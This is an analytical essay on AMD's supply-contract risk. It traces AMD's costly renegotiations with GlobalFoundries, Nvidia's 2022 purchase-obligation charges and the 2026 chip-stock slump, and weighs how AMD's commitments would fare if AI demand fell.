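AMD has already paid heavily to escape a long supply contract. It made its own chips until March 2009, when it moved its fabs into a new company, GlobalFoundries, with money from Abu Dhabi. The two companies signed a wafer supply agreement on 2 March, according to AMD's *Wafer Supply Agreement Amendment No. 1* (2011). AMD promised to buy nearly all its processors from GlobalFoundries, which gave the foundry a reliable customer but left AMD with almost no alternative supplier.

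At first AMD worried about getting too few chips, and its annual report for 2011 still listed "constrained supply of products from GF" (GlobalFoundries) among its uncertainties. In March 2012, AMD accepted take-or-pay terms for that year's wafers (AMD, 2012). It also paid GlobalFoundries $425 million for permission to make some 28-nanometer processors elsewhere, and gave up its remaining shares in the foundry. AMD reported a total charge of $703 million.

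Then PC sales slumped because the economy was weak and people were spending their money on phones and tablets (Tyson, 2012, *AMD spends $320 million to amend wafer supply agreement*). AMD's revenue for the third quarter of 2012 was $1.27 billion, down 25% from a year earlier. Its cost of sales fell by only 6%, so its gross margin dropped from 45% to 31%.

On 6 December 2012, AMD announced that it would buy only about $115 million of wafers from GlobalFoundries in the fourth quarter and pay $320 million to end the rest of that quarter's obligation (AMD, 2012). It would pay $80 million of that by the end of December, $40 million by April 2013 and the remaining $200 million at the end of 2013. It also committed to buy about $1.15 billion of wafers in 2013 and $250 million in the first quarter of 2014.

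AMD expected a net accounting charge of about $165 million, about half the cash cost, because it added $110 million of the payment to the value of its inventory and no longer owed GlobalFoundries $45 million from the March agreement.

bit-tech's *AMD's GlobalFoundries deal reveals weak demand* pointed out that AMD was paying $435 million for $115 million of wafers. It had cut its order by three quarters, according to the headline of Engadget's *AMD cuts silicon wafer order by three quarters, gets a nasty fine* (2012), which implies an original order of about $460 million. By that rough figure, AMD saved only about $25 million by canceling. The delay in payment may have helped it more, along with not having to package and test chips it couldn't sell.

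In about ten months, AMD had gone from warning about shortages to paying for wafers it didn't want. Its 2012 annual report (*Form 10-K*) listed PC market conditions and its ability to renegotiate the agreement again among the uncertainties.

AMD renegotiated several more times. The most expensive of these changes came in August 2016, when Lisa Su was already chief executive. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2016) describes purchase targets that rose every year through 2020. The companies had based the targets on AMD's business and market expectations at the time. If AMD bought less than the target, it had to pay part of the difference, so it would owe money if its purchases fell short of the five-year forecast.

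In return, AMD could use another foundry for some 14- and 7-nanometer products. It paid $100 million for this, plus a fee on certain wafers it bought elsewhere. It also gave an Abu Dhabi investment company a warrant to buy 75 million AMD shares at $5.98 each. AMD valued the warrant at $235 million and expected a total charge of $335 million, but it recorded $340 million that quarter. The warrant could cost shareholders much more. At a share price of $20, it would be worth about $1.05 billion.

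TechPowerUp's *AMD Announces Amendment to Wafer Supply Agreement With GLOBALFOUNDRIES* (2016) quotes Su as saying that the change gave AMD "increased flexibility" to work with other foundries. AMD needed that flexibility in 2018, when GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometer process two years into a five-year agreement that included a plan to work on it together. AMD made its 7-nanometer processors at TSMC instead. A long supply plan can therefore fail because of the supplier's technology even when the demand forecast is right.

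| Date | Main change | What AMD gave besides the price of wafers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Take-or-pay for 2012, and permission to make some 28-nanometer chips elsewhere | $425 million and its remaining stake |
| December 2012 | Smaller fourth-quarter order and fixed prices through 2013 | $320 million |
| August 2016 | Yearly targets through 2020, and permission to use another foundry for some newer chips | $100 million, fees on outside wafers and a warrant |
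| January 2019 | New targets through 2021, and free choice of foundry at 7 nanometers and below | No one-time payment |
| May 2021 | Purchases of about $1.6 billion for 2022 to 2024, with no exclusivity | Some payment in advance |
| December 2021 | Purchases raised to about $2.1 billion and extended through 2025 | Some payment in advance |

In 2012, AMD paid GlobalFoundries $320 million to take fewer wafers. It made the 2021 changes during a worldwide chip shortage, when it wanted GlobalFoundries to supply more wafers and guarantee it capacity.

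AMD is in a much stronger position in 2026. The termination payment equaled a quarter of its revenue in the third quarter of 2012. The same share of its third-quarter 2026 revenue would be about $3.4 billion, which AMD could pay from its cash. TSMC also has many more customers than GlobalFoundries had, so it could more easily find another use for capacity that AMD gave up.

AMD is more exposed in other ways. It needs wafers, memory and packaging from several companies, so it would have to renegotiate several contracts at once. It is free to leave TSMC, but moving a chip design to another foundry takes years.

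### Nvidia in 2022

Nvidia made a similar mistake without being tied to one supplier. In the three months to July 2022, its revenue was $6.7 billion, 17% less than the $8.1 billion it had forecast in May, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2022). Revenue from gaming chips fell 44% in one quarter. Demand from cryptocurrency miners was fading, the economy was weak in Europe and China, and shops already had too many graphics cards.

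Nvidia took a $1.22 billion charge in the second quarter of fiscal 2023. According to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia Q2 FY23 results*, about $570 million was for inventory, and $650 million covered both goods it had promised to buy but no longer expected to need and penalties for canceling orders and leaving reserved capacity unused.

The charges for the whole financial year were $2.17 billion, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2023 Results*. More than half, $1.13 billion, was for purchase obligations, which an investor looking only at Nvidia's inventory would have missed. Most of the excess was in the Ampere generation, which Nvidia was about to replace, and expected demand from China had fallen especially far.

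Nvidia's *2023 Annual Report* describes a supply chain that "swung from severe shortage to excess" in 2022. The change took a few months, far less than it takes to build a fab or even install a new packaging line.

### The cost of ordering too little

Nvidia then faced a shortage. In May 2023, nine months after the first charge, it announced that it was "significantly increasing our supply to meet surging demand" for data center chips. ChatGPT had come out in between. If Nvidia had responded to the 2022 charges by reducing long-term capacity for all its products, it would have had even fewer accelerators to sell in 2023.

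AMD was short of some parts even during the surplus. Supply problems limited its data center sales in the same quarter that its gaming sales collapsed. A company can therefore have too much capacity overall and still lose sales because it has the wrong kind.

Carmakers made the opposite mistake in 2020, when they canceled chip orders after the pandemic closed their factories. Chipmakers gave the capacity to electronics companies. When car sales recovered, the carmakers had to wait for chips, many of which cost only a few dollars each. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would reduce their 2021 production by 7.7 million vehicles and their revenue by $210 billion.

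AMD's forecast for 2027 implies roughly $94 billion of revenue. If AMD bought enough parts for that and customers bought 16% less, which is how far revenue fell short of its forecast in the summer of 2022, it would have about $6.6 billion of unused parts. If demand was 16% higher than planned, it would miss out on about $8.4 billion of gross margin. AMD could also use some of the leftover parts in 2028, whereas a customer that had gone to Nvidia might not come back. Su therefore has good reason to order a little too much, at least for the next year or two.

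In June 2026, TSMC's C.C. Wei said that customers wanted more than the company could supply and that it was trying "not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

### The doubts of 2026

Investors began to doubt the AI boom well before Su's tour. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, reached a record on 22 June 2026 and then fell 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008. 智通财经's *半导体“单边牛”崩塌！费城半导体指数单月暴跌21%，AI开支狂潮面临信任危机* (2026) attributed the fall to fears that large technology companies could not keep up their spending on AI. Investors also worried about growing competition and free AI models that needed less hardware.

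The index's closing values don't show the slump of about a third that MarketWatch reported for August. On 18 August the index stood at 12,107 (金融界, *费城半导体指数跌4% 创7月29日以来最大跌幅*, 2026), about 7% higher than at the end of July. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that July, October and November were the only months of 2026 in which the index had fallen by more than 10%. MarketWatch probably meant the drop of about 29% from the June record to the low in late July.

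The index fell another 15% in October. Investors worried about calls to slow AI development, rising interest rates and whether AI companies could pay for their plans. On 15 October TSMC said it saw no sign of weaker demand, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. It said it had taken into account its customers' finances, the power supply and the pace of construction, and had sent a team to the United States to check on power and data centers. It expected supply to be even tighter in 2027.

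The worst day was 5 November, two days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The index fell 12.25%, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026), and AMD's shares fell 17% to $404.40. Investors were wondering whether newly elected officials would restrict data center construction, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Tech Stocks Give Back Post-Election Gains as Chipmakers Fall* (2026) reported. 陳 (2026), in *晶片股蒸發5兆美元 四大利空一次看*, listed four causes of the wider sell-off:

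| Cause | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Limits on data centers | Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national pause in construction, and the incoming governor of Texas had promised to stop issuing permits for a time |
| Nvidia's leadership | Its founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive on 12 November |
| Interest rates | The Federal Reserve raised rates in September, and ten-year government bonds briefly yielded more than 5% |
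| Export controls | From 19 November, companies needed a license to export advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil |

Opposition to data centers had been growing for a year. Citi counted almost no local bans or pauses in the United States in mid-2025, more than 300 in June 2026 and more than 500 in October.

Share prices remained volatile. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that they jumped late in November after a chief executive, apparently Huang, was reinstated, then lost most of the gain the next day. The index ended the month 35.5% below its June record but still 33% higher than at the start of the year. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that it fell another 6.4% on 4 December, a day after passing 10,000 again.

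In an interview on the day of the sell-off, Su said the market "can be short-sighted". She did not expect demand for AI chips to slow soon, and argued that companies benefit from investing in computing before they need it. Ehsan replied that any chief executive would defend demand for their own products. He thought the sell-off would prove justified if AMD's largest customers slowed their orders before the 2027 expansion. New rules could also delay Helios racks for Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which would make AMD's growing inventory a problem.

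TSMC's Cliff Hou said on 23 November that no customer had changed its orders or shipments and that long-term demand was still strong, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026) in *台積電侯永清：AI成長趨勢不變 未見客戶調整訂單或出貨*. This is better evidence of demand than a share price, because TSMC receives the orders. DIGITIMES reported the same day that advanced capacity was still in short supply.

But TSMC's orders may be slow to reflect a drop in demand. If customers want 130 units and TSMC can make only 100, demand can fall by 20%, to 104, and TSMC will still sell everything it makes. Restrictions on construction would also take time to affect orders. Su had said that AMD's customers already had land, power and buildings for 2027, so a pause in new permits would mostly affect data centers due to open in 2028 or later. AMD is now asking suppliers to build capacity for those years, but a pause would have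 given customers little reason to change their 2026 orders.

### What would limit AMD's losses, and what would add to them

AMD's best protection is that its commitments fall due at different times. Only about $7.4 billion of its June total was due in 2028 or later, and AMD could survive losing all of that because it held $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments. The long-term memory agreements it mentioned in November may have increased the risk considerably, but AMD has not disclosed their size.

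AMD could also resell some of the supply it didn't need, particularly ordinary server memory. If demand were weak only for AMD's chips, for example because customers preferred Nvidia's, other companies would want its memory and its reserved capacity at TSMC, so AMD might get out of its contracts at little cost.

A slump in the whole AI market would be much worse for AMD, because Nvidia would be trying to unload the same kinds of parts and capacity. In April 2023 Nvidia had $7.27 billion of purchase and capacity obligations, about equal to its quarterly revenue, according to its *Q1FY24 CFO Commentary*. By October 2026 its supply commitments were more than three times its quarterly revenue. If Nvidia tried to sell even a tenth of them, it would be offering $39 billion worth, more than AMD's entire purchase commitments in June.

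TSMC and the memory makers are expanding at once, so new factories would push prices down further. Each supplier may be building a sensible amount for the orders it expects, but they all depend on spending by the same few AI companies.

AMD's dependence on a few large customers adds to the danger. Suppose four customers each buy a quarter of its accelerators, and each has a 20% chance of halving its order. If they decide independently, one customer's cut would reduce accelerator sales by 12.5%, and the chance that all four cut back is 0.16%. If they all react to the same event, such as a national pause in data center construction, AMD has a 20% chance of losing half its accelerator sales. The average loss is 10% in both cases, but losing half would be much harder to prepare for.

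The same slump would make some of AMD's other obligations more expensive. AMD has guaranteed some partners' data center leases and committed to invest in Anthropic, so a customer in trouble could stop buying accelerators and also leave AMD paying rent or holding shares that had lost value.

More customer deposits and minimum purchases would protect AMD only while customers could pay. OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on investors, who would probably be least willing to fund them in a slump. AMD might have to choose between enforcing a contract and keeping a customer it would want when demand recovered.

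AMD's suppliers might in turn let it postpone deliveries in exchange for a larger order later, as GlobalFoundries did in 2012 when it accepted a smaller fourth-quarter order along with new commitments for 2013. AMD might also pay more than it legally owed, because it would need its suppliers to build for it again in the next boom. Suppliers to the chipmaker that Terwiesch and colleagues studied delivered more slowly after it canceled orders.
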